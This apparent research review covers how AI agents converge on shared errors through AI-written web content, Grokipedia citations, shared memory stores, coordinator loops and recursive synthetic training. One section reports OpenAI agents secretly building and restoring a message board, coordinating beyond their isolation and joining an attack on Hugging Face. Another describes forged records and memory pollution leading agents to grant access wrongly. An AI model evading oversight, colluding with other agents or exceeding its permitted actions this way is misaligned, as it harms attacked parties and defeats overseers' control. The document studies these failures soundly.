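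Chance partly determined which answer survived. When asked for the best streamers on the video site Twitch, GPT-5.2 at first gave ten different lists. After five rounds, all ten lists named the same people. One streamer who had been on half of the original lists was now on all ten, and another who had often appeared was on none. Nine repeats of the simulation ended with different sets of names, much as different songs won in different worlds of the Music Lab rerun.

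The ten answers in each round can represent ten agents that run on the same model and ask the same question. Their shortlists of solvent suppliers would vary before the loop starts and match afterwards. Each agent could then cite a web page in support, but the page would add no evidence because it only repeats what the model had already answered.

Graphite cannot tell whether the model cites pages because they match its style or just because they agree with its conclusion. The firm has not tested the model on pages written in its style but with a different answer, which would distinguish the two explanations. It also has not tested one model on pages that another model wrote from its own answers, so these results do not show that agents on different models would converge in the same way.

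The simulations also leave out things that could slow or prevent a collapse. Nobody adds new human pages to the pool, and every added article answers exactly the question the model will face next. Graphite lists possible remedies, such as filtering out near-duplicates or telling the model to favour variety, but did not test them. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* stresses that the work does not prove real AI search is collapsing. Graphite's data give some reason to doubt that it is. Before the simulation began, AI had already written about 40% of the original pages for the list questions, yet only about 3% of those questions had collapsed.

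### Grokipedia as a source

Grokipedia, the online encyclopedia that Elon Musk launched in October 2025, is the best-documented case of assistants citing an AI-written reference work. *What did Elon change?* (2025) collected nearly all of its 885,279 original articles and found that 56% derived from Wikipedia, with an average similarity of 90% to the Wikipedia version. An agent that finds the same claim in both encyclopedias may therefore have only one source for it.

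Law (2026), in *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, counted 356,200 citations of Grokipedia by AI assistants up to March 2026, using data from Ahrefs, the search-analytics company he works for. Wikipedia had 70 times as many citations (24.9 million) but 1,615 times as many visits from search engines. Relative to its search traffic, Grokipedia was therefore cited far more often than Wikipedia, and it has fewer human readers to notice its mistakes.

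Grokipedia makes up a small share of what assistants cite, though estimates disagree. Webtree Online gives an Ahrefs count in which Grokipedia was cited in 263,000 of 13.6 million ChatGPT answers, or about 1.9%. According to Storyboard18, the marketing firm Profound puts Grokipedia at 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations. Part of the gap arises because one answer usually has many citations. Allaham and Diakopoulos found an average of about 15 for ChatGPT, at which 1.9% of answers would be roughly 0.13% of citations, still about ten times Profound's figure. The rest of the gap may come from differences in the questions each firm tracks.

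The average also doesn't show which subjects the citations occur on. Dataconomy describes a test by The Guardian in which GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia nine times while answering just over a dozen questions. It cited Grokipedia on more obscure subjects, including claims about the historian Richard Evans that The Guardian had already debunked, but not on subjects where Grokipedia's errors were well known, such as the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. Few other pages cover the obscure subjects, so an agent has less to check an error against. Obscure material is also Grokipedia's strength. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, credits it with finding details in little-visited parts of the internet.

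A correction to a shared source reaches every reader at once, but someone has to make it. Mike Masnick (2026), on the blog Techdirt, relays an investigation by the legal site Lawfare that found Grokipedia had stopped processing suggested edits in April 2026. Grokipedia's page on SpaceX still lacked the company's June stock-market listing, although several users had submitted it.

Assistants may already be relying on Grokipedia less. According to data in Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Seeing Decline In Google Search Visibility*, ChatGPT and two Google services began citing it less often around the start of February 2026, just as it lost visibility in Google's ordinary results. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows*, reports that government health, research and regulatory sites rose in ChatGPT's US citation rankings while explainer sites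 fell.

### Groups with no outside information

The loop through the web still lets in some new information. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when none comes in. In their basic set-up, three copies of a model talk to one another with no topic, task or assigned roles, and each can retrieve only the group's earlier conversation. They ran this three times for each of five models, with 1,000 rounds per run, and tested five more models in shorter experiments.

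The groups kept using new words but explored few new meanings. On a scale where 0 means identical in meaning, the second half of a conversation was on average only 0.19 away from its first ten rounds. Kong and colleagues call this semantic collapse. Human discussions on Reddit of the same topics and length covered a clearly wider range of meanings.

They then tried 13 kinds of intervention:

- **Changes to how the models write:** more or less randomness, longer answers, and a decoding method that avoids repetition.
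- **Changes to what they read:** no long-term memory, memory selected for variety, different prompts and personas, and bursts of random material every 30 rounds.
- **Changes to the group:** one to ten members, models from different developers, and two other software frameworks for running the conversation.
- **Changes to the models themselves:** versions with fewer safety restrictions, an internal adjustment that made a model less eager to agree, and reinforcement learning that rewarded varied output.

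None of these methods reliably restored variety of meaning. Raising the randomness setting from 0 to 2 increased the vocabulary of Microsoft's Phi-4 model 36-fold, but the distance its conversations moved from their starting point fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Reinforcement learning made separate conversations differ more from one another, but only because the model repeated different nonsense in each.

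Reducing the models' tendency to agree made no difference, and a single model that read only its own output levelled off in the same way. This suggests that the cause is feeding text back to the models rather than social conformity. Kong and colleagues found that words common early in a conversation kept appearing while rare ones disappeared. In one Llama model, they also identified internal components that find earlier passages and make the model more likely to repeat them.

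The evidence that these groups have little variety is stronger than the evidence that they lose it over time. A conversation that stays on one subject would also remain close to its starting point. The more direct measure, which estimates the number of distinct meanings in a stretch of text as a share of the maximum, fell by only 0.02 from early to late rounds, while the gap between people and models on a similar measure was 0.31. Most interventions also had only three runs per model, so the experiment could have missed modest improvements.

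Despite the collapse, a classifier could still tell which model had written a late passage, and the models drifted in different directions on some themes, such as individualism against collectivism. Different models did converge in Wang and colleagues' miniature web, but they shared one pool of posts and answered one question. Kong and colleagues did not supply the groups with a steady flow of new documents, so their failed interventions do not show whether outside evidence would restore variety.

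### When AI rewriting adds variety

AI-written text can also make a body of articles more varied. Johansen and Baumann (2025), in *Autonomous AI imitators increase diversity in homogeneous information ecosystems*, took all 104,761 news articles that Danish outlets published online in 2022 and grouped them by event. They had GPT-4o rewrite up to half of the articles in the style of particular outlets, either by imitating one article or by combining two. They then measured how similar in meaning the articles about each event were.

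The effect of rewriting depended on how varied the original coverage was. Many of the original articles relied on Denmark's national news agency, so the coverage was fairly uniform, and both kinds of rewriting made it more varied. When Johansen and Baumann removed the agency-based articles, the remaining coverage was more varied. Imitating a single article then reduced variety, while combining two still increased it.

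The prompts helped produce this result because they told the model to keep the facts but make each article distinctive. The experiment also had only one round, so the model never rewrote its own rewrites. The benefit per AI-written article was largest when these articles made up 10% of the total, and had disappeared by the time they made up half. The rewrites were shorter than the human articles, contained fewer names and numbers, and varied less in how closely they resembled one another.

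Rewriting a report in different ways does not add independent evidence. If an agency report gives the wrong casualty figure, 20 rewrites of it may differ in wording and emphasis, but each will repeat the figure or leave it out. The varied wording also makes it harder for an agent comparing the articles to see that they have one origin. Combining two articles can add a second account of the event, but only if the two outlets did their own reporting and the model keeps any disagreement between them.

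Retrieval from varied pages can therefore preserve variety, as it did in Graphite's control run, as long as enough of those pages have separate origins. Producing such pages takes money. In the economic model in *AI and the Collapse of the www* (Chan, 2026), AI answers divert the visits that fund original content. If a platform gives too little weight to the cost of replacing that content, it sends publishers too few readers, and original information that is expensive to produce can disappear even when every answer is accurate.

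## Shared memory, forums and coordinators

The briefing and the encyclopedia come from outside the group of agents that read them, but agents that work together also write for one another. Suppose the thousand firms form a buying group whose purchasing agents share notes on suppliers. If one agent misreads an invoice and records the mistake in the notes, it can mislead the other 999, even if the briefing is correct.

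Agents can share notes through a memory store, which they search when they need a fact, or through a message board, where they post and reply. *When Agents Talk* (2026) counted 228,684 posts from more than 39,500 accounts in 17 days on Moltbook, a public forum for agents. A group can also have a coordinator, an agent that collects everyone's work and sends them all a summary.

### Tencent's Team Memory

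In August 2026, the Chinese company Tencent released a test version of Team Memory, open-source software that gives a team's agents a common store. According to *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team* (Kerner, 2026), the store holds facts and decisions from past conversations, procedures from finished work, documents rewritten as linked pages, and a map of the team's code. New items are private until someone shares them with the team, chosen users or a particular agent.

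The store saves people from re-explaining a project to every new agent. Missing information is a common cause of mistakes. In a June 2026 survey that Kerner cites, 57% of companies had traced a confident but wrong answer from an agent to missing or inconsistent context.

Tencent Cloud's *TencentDB Agent Memory Tops 20,000 GitHub Stars in 90 Days* (2026) describes a memory store that works with agents from several vendors and keeps its contents when a team changes models. A firm could therefore replace every model it uses and still keep the mistakes the old models saved there.

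Team Memory records each item's owner, version, status and history of use. But Kerner found nothing in Tencent's documentation about how to correct or retire a fact that other agents have already used, or how to settle a conflict between two agents' memories. The history of use would help a team find the agents that read a wrong item, but the team would still have to find the decisions and new notes those agents based on it.

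### How a guess becomes a fact

Many memory products use a model to extract short facts from conversations instead of storing the conversations word for word. This step can remove the speaker's name and any doubt the speaker expressed.

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested memory systems for agents that decide who may use a computer system. In the test conversations, a user casually mentioned that Alice had become an administrator. Two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, turned all five versions of this remark into a flat statement that Alice was an administrator, while a store that kept the original wording never did. Changing the model that extracts facts in mem0 made little difference, since each of the four models tested removed the doubt from at least four of the five remarks.

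The same thing can happen when nobody says anything false. In another test, Alice was an administrator but later lost that status. When the same conversation mentioned the change, both products updated their records, and the agent made no wrong grants in 16 requests. When the change happened elsewhere, the old statement stayed in the store with no sign that it was out of date. The agent then wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

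Kwon also put the false claim directly into the prompt, in different wordings, to see what the agents responded to.

| How the prompt described Alice | Requests wrongly granted, range across five models |
|---|---|
| An administrator, as plain fact | 81% |
| An administrator, according to a user | 47–81% |
| An administrator, according to an official record (forged) | 81% |
| "Reportedly" an administrator | 68–81% |
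| "Probably" an administrator | 0–40% |
| An administrator, by a record that nobody had verified | 0–1% |

The 81% depends on the mix of requests in the test, so the differences between rows matter more than the figure itself. The agents responded to how confidently a claim was worded and very little to who had made it. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) compares agents' memories to the sleeper effect in psychology, in which a claim from an unreliable source keeps its influence after people forget where they heard it.

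When Kwon told the extraction model to preserve a speaker's doubt, the rate of wrongly granted requests fell from 45% to 10%, and the agent referred twice as many cases to a person. Adding a warning label to a confident note was less reliable. Giving agents a second source, a staff directory, worked best, and none of the three models tested then granted a wrong request or referred a case unnecessarily. The directory was always right, so this test does not cover two sources that share an error. All the conversations were invented for the experiment, so the percentages are not estimates of how often real agents go wrong.

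### One false entry and many readers

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, tracked false entries in a shared memory store that teams of six agents read from and wrote to for six rounds. All the facts were fictional, so no model could already know them. At the end, a separate model answered a question using only the store.

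When the store held one false entry on the subject and no true one, the model repeated the falsehood as fact 97% to 99% of the time, partly because it had nothing else to consult. When the store also held a true entry, the model gave only the false answer in 15% of cases and both answers in another 29%. With both entries present, Claude Opus 5 mentioned the falsehood in 16% of cases, compared with 60% for a small Qwen model.

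The protection weakened as false entries accumulated. When there were three or more false entries and one true entry, the model gave the false answer without the true one 42% of the time.

Li, Wang and colleagues tried several filters to decide which claims may enter the store. The duplicate remover in mem0 absorbed 67% of the accepted claims in one model's runs and 86% in another's, but about as many stores ended up with a false entry as before. A rule that required two independent sources kept out at least 69% of false claims, but also at least 87% of true ones. It often counted a reworded copy as a second source.

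Accepting only claims from official sources worked better, letting in 12% to 16% of the false claims. But when the researchers labelled a false copy as an official document, the answering model repeated the falsehood in 70% of cases. Even a filter given exact information about which sources had copied which accepted 95% of the false claims that came from two separate sources.

In this experiment, reading the store led agents to repeat errors more than to create them. When the researchers stopped the Claude agents from reading it, the agents went from submitting 8.3 claims per run to 2.2, but the number of false entries over 60 runs fell only from 28 to 27. The errors had come from the documents the agents received. The store accepted every claim in these runs, so the experiment does not show whether the extra repetition would help a false claim get past a filter that counts supporters.

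### Why a correction may not reach the readers

Suppose 20 notes in the buying group's store describe a supplier as bankrupt, and someone adds one note correcting them. If all 21 notes are equally relevant and an agent's search returns five at random, the results include the correction about 24% of the time (5/21).

*Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026) found this kind of crowding in the memory of a single agent. After the researchers stored a verified correction, notes the agent had derived from the old answer still made up many of its search results. Preventing the agent from writing more notes did not remove the old notes' advantage. A method that limited how many related notes a search could return and excluded outdated ones improved accuracy in both models tested.

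Checking new records against the majority of existing ones can make a memory store less accurate. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), an agent repeatedly read its own store and wrote new records in good faith. Up to 99% of the store became false, even without an attacker. Once most records were false, a majority check accepted new falsehoods that agreed with them and rejected corrections.

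To undo an error, a team has to know which notes came from it. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists four main failures of shared memory: loss of this information, leaks, outdated entries that keep spreading, and unresolved contradictions. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends that each note carry a record of its source, when it was written, its later uses, and any conflict or withdrawal.

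Some slants do not survive in memory. In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) stored example answers that a judge had chosen partly for their length, then let later agents use them. An older DeepSeek model's behaviour shifted by 13.2 on the study's scale, but the shift fell to 2.0 when a model summarized the examples first. A newer DeepSeek model and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not change. A preference for answers that cite authorities did not spread in any of 15 controlled runs. The study is small, with only one run on the Claude model, but it suggests that summarizing can remove a stylistic habit, even though in Kwon's tests summarizing made doubtful claims sound more certain.

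### A coordinator that reports back to everyone

A coordinator does not wait for agents to search for a note. It sends the same text to all of them, again and again. Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied groups that work in this loop:

1. Each agent reads the current shared text and returns a score with written reasons.
2. The coordinator combines these into a new shared text.
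3. Every agent receives the new text and scores again.

The groups went through five rounds, and the researchers ran each set-up ten times. In most groups, all the agents used the same model and differed only in their instructions.

| Task | Agents that give scores | What they all receive | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Four reviewers, who check security, efficiency, correctness and readability | Revised code from an agent that writes it | 280 requests designed to elicit insecure code |
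| Hiring | Four evaluators with different specialities | One another's comments, joined together without a summary | 8,000 synthetic résumés |
| Peer review | Three reviewers with different outlooks | A summary of the discussion and an author agent's reply | 1,950 submissions to ICLR 2025, an AI conference |

Ganesh and colleagues measured three changes in the scores. Conformity is a fall in the variance of the agents' scores from one round to the next. Polarization means that the average score moves closer to the nearer end of the scale. Inertia means that the average changes less than it did in the round before. If *y*(*t*) is the average score in round *t*, there is inertia when

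|*y*(*t* + 2) − *y*(*t* + 1)| < |*y*(*t* + 1) − *y*(*t*)|

For example, suppose four evaluators rate a candidate out of 5 in three rounds, giving 2, 3, 4 and 5, then 3, 4, 4 and 5, then 4, 4, 4 and 5. The variance falls from 1.25 to 0.5 to 0.19, which is conformity. The average rises from 3.5 to 4 to 4.25, which is polarization, and the second rise is half the size of the first, which is inertia.

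All three changes occurred in all three tasks. By the last round, the variance of the scores had fallen to about half its original level or less in most groups. The average moved by as much as half a point towards an end of the scale, and its last change was typically less than a fifth the size of its first. Polarization was weakest in the hiring task.

A group that discusses a question well and settles on the right answer would show the same pattern. Reviewers should also raise their scores if the code improves. The argument that these groups did harm therefore depends on the results of their work.

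In coding, the loop reduced the overall rate of security flaws by up to 50%. But among programs that the reviewers rated at least 3 out of 5 for readiness, some kinds of flaw became more common from round to round. One lets an outsider redirect a site's visitors to another address, and another allows false entries in a program's log. These flaws increased partly because the reviewers became more lenient and approved more flawed code, and partly because the coding agent introduced them more often. Several models had the same weaknesses, so separate firms using such groups of agents could end up with the same flaws in unrelated programs.

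In a hiring experiment, each résumé had 40 versions, which hinted at different genders and ethnicities through details such as hobbies and volunteer work. The researchers instructed one evaluator to favour some groups over others for two rounds, then removed the instruction. The bias spread to the other evaluators and persisted. In tests on one Qwen model, longer influence left more bias, and influence in early rounds affected the final scores far more than the same influence in later rounds. The first 30 agents had a similar advantage in the Music Lab rerun.

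The gap between the average scores of different research areas widened over the rounds of peer review, and the same areas did well or badly with every model. Some areas may have had better papers that year, which could explain a gap in the first round. But that is a less natural explanation for why the gap grew, because the reviewers were reading the same papers in each round.

Ganesh and colleagues then tested two remedies. Repeating a run with different random choices changed individual scores and lines of code, but the same failures recurred. Mixing models did not prevent the failures in any of the three tasks either.

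In the test of mixed models, only the hiring task used a different model for each panel member. In coding, one model wrote the code and a second played all four reviewers. In peer review, one model played all three reviewers, and only the author and the summarizer used different models. The bias still spread in hiring, which fits the formula of Ross and colleagues because the evaluators still read the same text.

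### Facts that only one agent knows

A coordinator or a shared store can pass on only what agents report. Psychologists study this problem in human groups with a hidden profile, a task in which the facts everyone knows favour a wrong choice and the facts that reveal the right one are divided among the members. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 review of these studies, which found that groups spent much more time on facts they had in common than on facts only one member knew.

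Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of four agents discussed and then voted on a choice between two options in areas such as hiring, investment and property. In 400 trials per model, groups running Claude Mythos 5 picked the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. If the four agents had each tossed a coin, at least three would have chosen the better option 31% of the time.

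*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) found a similar gap in 15 older models from four companies. Across 65 tasks, agents in groups were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. In one task, a group has to choose where to send people during a disaster. One agent knows that a river is just below the level of a bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The group can rule out the bridge only by combining the two facts.

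People also did this badly. On three of the tasks, human participants were right 38.5% of the time after discussion and 60.4% of the time when they had all the facts. GPT-4.1 agents scored 23.3% after discussion and 73.3% with all the facts on the same tasks.

The agents could use the missing facts once they had them. On 18 of the tasks, Li, Naito and Shirado compared ordinary discussion with three changes to it:

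| Arrangement | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| A secretary agent summarizes each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| A structured exchange of facts and doubts | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent discloses all its facts at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The secretary helped Gemini much more than GPT-4.1. In the structured exchange, each agent had to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarized the best evidence and the remaining doubts before voting. The exchange helped Gemini about as much as the secretary did, and it helped GPT-4.1 far more than the secretary did, without anyone telling the agents that they held different facts.

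Discussion helped larger groups less, raising accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. Groups of different sizes had different tasks, and the groups of seven had only five tasks, so the exact decline is uncertain.

The two studies differ on whether better models solve the problem. Anthropic found that success rose with capability among its own models, while Li, Naito and Shirado found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well its groups did. Capability may matter more within one company's models, which share much of their training, than between companies. Both studies deliberately used tasks in which the facts that all agents share are misleading, so groups should fail less often on ordinary decisions.

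### The OpenAI message board

Agents can also share information when their designers want them to work alone. In 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a difficult cybersecurity test, each supposed to work independently. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found one another on a secret message board that an agent had created and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

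Nextgov's *OpenAI agents rebuilt internal message board in lead-up to Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how agents from separate experiments used a message board to build on one another's work for roughly two months. They restored the board after OpenAI removed it. The board linked experiments that OpenAI had treated as separate, so what one agent learned could help another that had never worked with it.

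*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, which Anderson wrote for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research funder, examines how the agents influenced one another. They reused what others had posted, and at least one justified continuing the attack by noting that its peers were doing it. Both the methods and this justification could spread through the same board.

Anderson warns that the strength of this influence is unclear. An agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat on the test, so the agents that read the board may have been unusually willing to join in. Nobody has compared them with similar agents that never saw it, which would show how much of their behaviour the board caused. OpenAI had also turned off its usual monitoring and used models that were less likely to refuse cybersecurity requests.

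### When a forum helps

Anthropic gave agents a forum in an experiment on finding software flaws. Each of 45 agents had its own virtual computer and the same instructions to search 15 open-source projects. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new.

Using Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws while producing 27 million tokens (units of text). Independent agents on the same model, each assigned a section of code, found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens. The group found about three times as many flaws per token, but roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the core code that the independent agents were limited to. Within the core code, Anthropic judged the two methods about equally efficient.

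Together, the agents with a forum and the independent agents found 275 flaws, only 12 of which both groups found. The forum group missed nine of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, so the forum did not replace independent work. The agents with a forum built their own tools and specialized in different kinds of flaw, which means shared information need not make agents act alike.

The forum's share of the gain is unclear, because the group could also choose where to search and the independent agents could not. Giving the independent agents the same freedom would separate the two effects. The task also suits a forum unusually well, because an agent can check a reported flaw against the code, and one agent's missed flaw does not spoil another's work.

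Agents have more trouble when their work has to fit together. Anthropic gave groups of up to 80 agents a forum and a shared code repository and asked each group to build a fantasy game. The games were poor with every model, and appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. Agents running older models often wrote conflicting changes and abandoned them. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts, but mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 agents regularly worked on the same files and still got most of their changes into the finished code.

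## Synthetic training data passed from model to model

One model's text can also reach many agents through training, because developers often train models on text that other models wrote. Some do this deliberately because the examples are cheap, and others do it unknowingly when they collect text from the web.

### Model collapse in the simplest case

Suppose a developer collects 100 human forecasts of the price of cardboard, drawn from a normal distribution with an average of $100 and a standard deviation of $10. The developer calculates the sample's average and variance and uses them to define a new normal distribution, which is the first model. The developer then draws 100 forecasts from this model, fits a second model to them, and keeps repeating this without reusing the human forecasts.

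The variance shrinks because each fit measures how far the forecasts lie from their own average. A sample lies slightly closer to its own average than to the true one, so with *n* samples the fitted variance is too small, on average, by a factor of 1 − 1/*n*. Every generation repeats the loss:

expected variance after *t* generations = original variance × (1 − 1/*n*)ᵗ

With 100 samples, the expected variance falls by 1% a generation, to about 37% of the original after 100 generations. Most chains of models end up below that average, because a few that keep much more variance pull it up. Half keep less than about 13%.

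A standard correction removes the 1% bias from each fit, so the expected variance stays constant. Yet half of the chains would keep less than about 36% of their original variance after 100 generations. Random rises and falls in the variance do not cancel, because they multiply. For example, a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the variance.

The average also drifts because each sample's average differs from that of the model that produced it. After 100 generations without the correction, the average is typically about $8 away from $100. Ten developers who each ran a separate chain would end up with narrow ranges of forecasts around ten different prices. If they all trained on the output of one chain instead, their models would share the same narrow range and the same error, so the chain would both homogenize and steer the models.

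The claim that this happens to AI models comes from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). The paper proves that even with the correction, the variance of such a chain eventually falls to zero. It distinguishes early model collapse, in which a model loses rare content, from late model collapse, in which its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. Models lose rare content first because a sample can miss it entirely. If one forecast in 100 mentions a particular supplier, a sample of 100 forecasts has a 37% chance of omitting it. If that happens, no later model in the chain can recover it.

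Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new training set by continuing each passage, trained a fresh copy on the result, and repeated this for several generations. Later models were worse at predicting the original text. They produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that it would never have produced, so the process introduced new errors as well as reducing variety. When each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

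The experiment somewhat overstates how much variety is lost through training alone, because the models generated text with beam search. This method looks for the most likely continuation, so it leaves out unusual text even before the next model trains on it.

### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that developers do not throw away their old data when they train a new model. They trained sequences of small language models on a collection of simple children's stories. The error on real test stories rose from generation to generation when the stories each model generated replaced the previous training set, but stayed level or fell when they were added to all the earlier data.

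The accumulating models also had more training data, which could have explained their success. To check, the researchers gave the replacing models equally large sets of purely synthetic stories. These models still got worse, though more slowly.

In a simple linear model where every new batch of data adds the same amount of random error, the total error stays bounded only if earlier batches are kept. If each batch replaces everything before it, its full squared error is added to the total, which grows as 1 + 1 + 1 + …. If all earlier batches stay in the training set, the batch in generation *i* is only 1/*i* of the data, so it adds only 1/*i*² of its full squared error. The total then never exceeds 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64 times the squared error from one batch.

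| Training data in each generation | Squared error after 100 generations, relative to the first model |
|---|---|
| Newest synthetic batch only | 100 |
| Synthetic data only, but more of it each time | about 5.2 |
| All real and synthetic data so far | at most 1.64 |

Some features of the data can be lost even when the average error is limited. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model that generates faces, accumulating data slowed the rise in error but did not stop it. The faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear.

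Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 publications. Some researchers use the term for any increase in error, others for error that grows without limit, and others for the loss of variety or rare content, so they can disagree about the same data. In one study, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran the study called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse.

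Schaeffer and colleagues expect models trained on a growing mixture of real and synthetic data not to become useless, but to lose some rare content, though they cannot say how much or how soon. They calculate that with as much text as people have already published, it would take trillions of model generations before a model could produce only one output. This calculation assumes that each model copies its data perfectly except for random sampling error. Rare content could disappear much sooner if a developer generates text with beam search or another method that favours likely text.

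### How much data to add, and which

A developer with no real data left can still limit the damage by generating more data with each generation. Xu, He and Cheng (2025) prove in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* that the amount must grow faster than in proportion to the number of generations. If it doubles every generation in a chain that starts from 100 real forecasts, the estimate of the average price is never worse than one made from 50 real forecasts. But the 20th doubling requires about 105 million synthetic forecasts. If the fitting method is noticeably biased, the amount must grow even faster.

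Other developers receive new real data but cannot keep the old, for example because a privacy law makes them delete customers' records. Synthetic data can help them because it preserves some of what the deleted records contained. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) works out how much weight to give it. If each generation has equal amounts of new real data and synthetic data, the best weight on the real data is about 62%, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. For an estimate of an average price, the squared error then settles 38% below what the new real data alone would give. If the real data gets less than a third of the weight, the developer would do better to ignore the synthetic data.

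To apply these weights, the developer has to know which data is synthetic. He et al. suggest using watermarks and detection software. That may work for output from the developer's own models, but the detector that Allaham and Diakopoulos used on web pages missed many AI-written articles.

Many developers also filter synthetic data and keep only the best of it, which can bring back the loss of variety that accumulating data prevents. In the cardboard example, a developer who keeps every earlier batch retains about 98% of the expected variance, however long the chain runs. If the developer instead adds only the half of each model's new forecasts that are closest to the average, with batches of equal size, the variance falls to about 14% of the original after 10 generations and about 2% after 100, even though the human forecasts never leave the training set.

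*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves that model collapse occurs whenever a filter keeps favouring data close to one fixed ideal. The paper focuses mainly on organisations such as hospitals, which may judge synthetic records by how closely they resemble those of their own few patients. Each record that passes looks realistic to that hospital, but kinds of patient it rarely sees gradually disappear from the data. In the paper's experiments, several organisations reduced this loss by building a common standard of comparison without exchanging their raw records. The same reasoning suggests that if many developers filter their data with one judging model, that model's bias will narrow all their models in the same direction.

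Synthetic data can also affect which variables a model uses. Before fitting a model, statisticians often rank hundreds or thousands of variables by how well each predicts the outcome, then discard the weakest. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, show that if earlier models supplied the outcomes, this step can discard variables that matter. Later training on the remaining variables cannot make up for the loss. Keeping old data helps only if the important variables still rank above the others in the combined data. If the ranking has reversed, adding more data of the same kind makes it more certain that the wrong variables will be kept.

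### When developers train on a common pool

In all of these chains, a model learns from its own predecessors. On the web, developers also collect text that their competitors' models wrote. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' generated outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2025) models this exchange. In its setup, each developer has its own private data, and all of them have the same public data. In each generation, every model adds its output to a common pool, and each developer trains its next model on a mixture of the pool and the original real data.

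Private knowledge can spread through the pool without any developer sharing its private data. Suppose one developer has records of sea freight, another of road freight and a third of air freight. If the other two developers train their models on what the first developer's model writes about ships, those models learn something about sea freight. Vu and colleagues prove for a linear version of this setup that, under certain conditions, each developer's model ends up with a weighted average of what all the developers' real data would have taught. The more similar the weights in these averages are across developers, the more alike their models become.

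In simulations with four developers, adding a small to moderate share of pooled data made the models more accurate, especially when the developers' private data differed a lot. But if pooled data completely replaces the real data, the error grows with every generation, as it does for a single model trained only on its own output.

Vu and colleagues then tried this with three copies of OPT-350m, another small Meta model. One copy got a private set of science questions, another got school mathematics problems, and the third got a different set of school science questions. The models went through 15 generations with 12,500 training examples in each. Either none, half or all of the examples came from the common pool.

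Without the pool, each model did worse than the others on the tasks it had not trained on. In one comparison, a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the correct answers, was about 3 on another model's task, while that other model's loss was about 2. When half of the training data came from the pool, the first model's loss also fell to about 2. The models gained skills from one another and became about equally good at each task, whether their real data was private, public or a mixture. The two models with science questions helped each other most.

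Two details limit what the experiment shows about correlated error. Each model filled the pool by completing prompts from its own private set, so the pool contained those prompts as well as the models' answers. Ordinary web text would reveal much less about a competitor's data. The experiment also compared only the models' losses, and two models with the same loss can make different mistakes. Measuring the error correlation *r* would require comparing the models' answers question by question.

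The linear model gives a reason to expect *r* to rise. Every developer trains on the same pool, so the pool's random errors enter all of their models. Vu and colleagues also point out that developers' original training sets already overlap. For instance, many early language models trained on text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Similar behaviour in today's models therefore does not prove that they learned it from one another.

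### Which models hold the others steady

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents models as points, with an arrow from each model to every model that trains on its output. Sources that never change, such as an archive of human text, have no incoming arrows. In this framework, a model collapses if any of its data comes, directly or through other models, from a model that can't be reached by following the arrows from an unchanging source.

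For example, suppose model A trains only on its own output, while model B trains on A's output and an archive of human text. A collapses because nothing corrects its drift. B also collapses, despite the archive, because A's growing errors keep entering its training data. A third model doesn't collapse if it learns only from a model trained solely on the archive, even though it never trains on human text directly.

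A model that stops updating also counts as an unchanging source. Its errors stop growing but remain, and they pass to every model that learns from it. Models can therefore avoid collapse in this sense and still share a large error.

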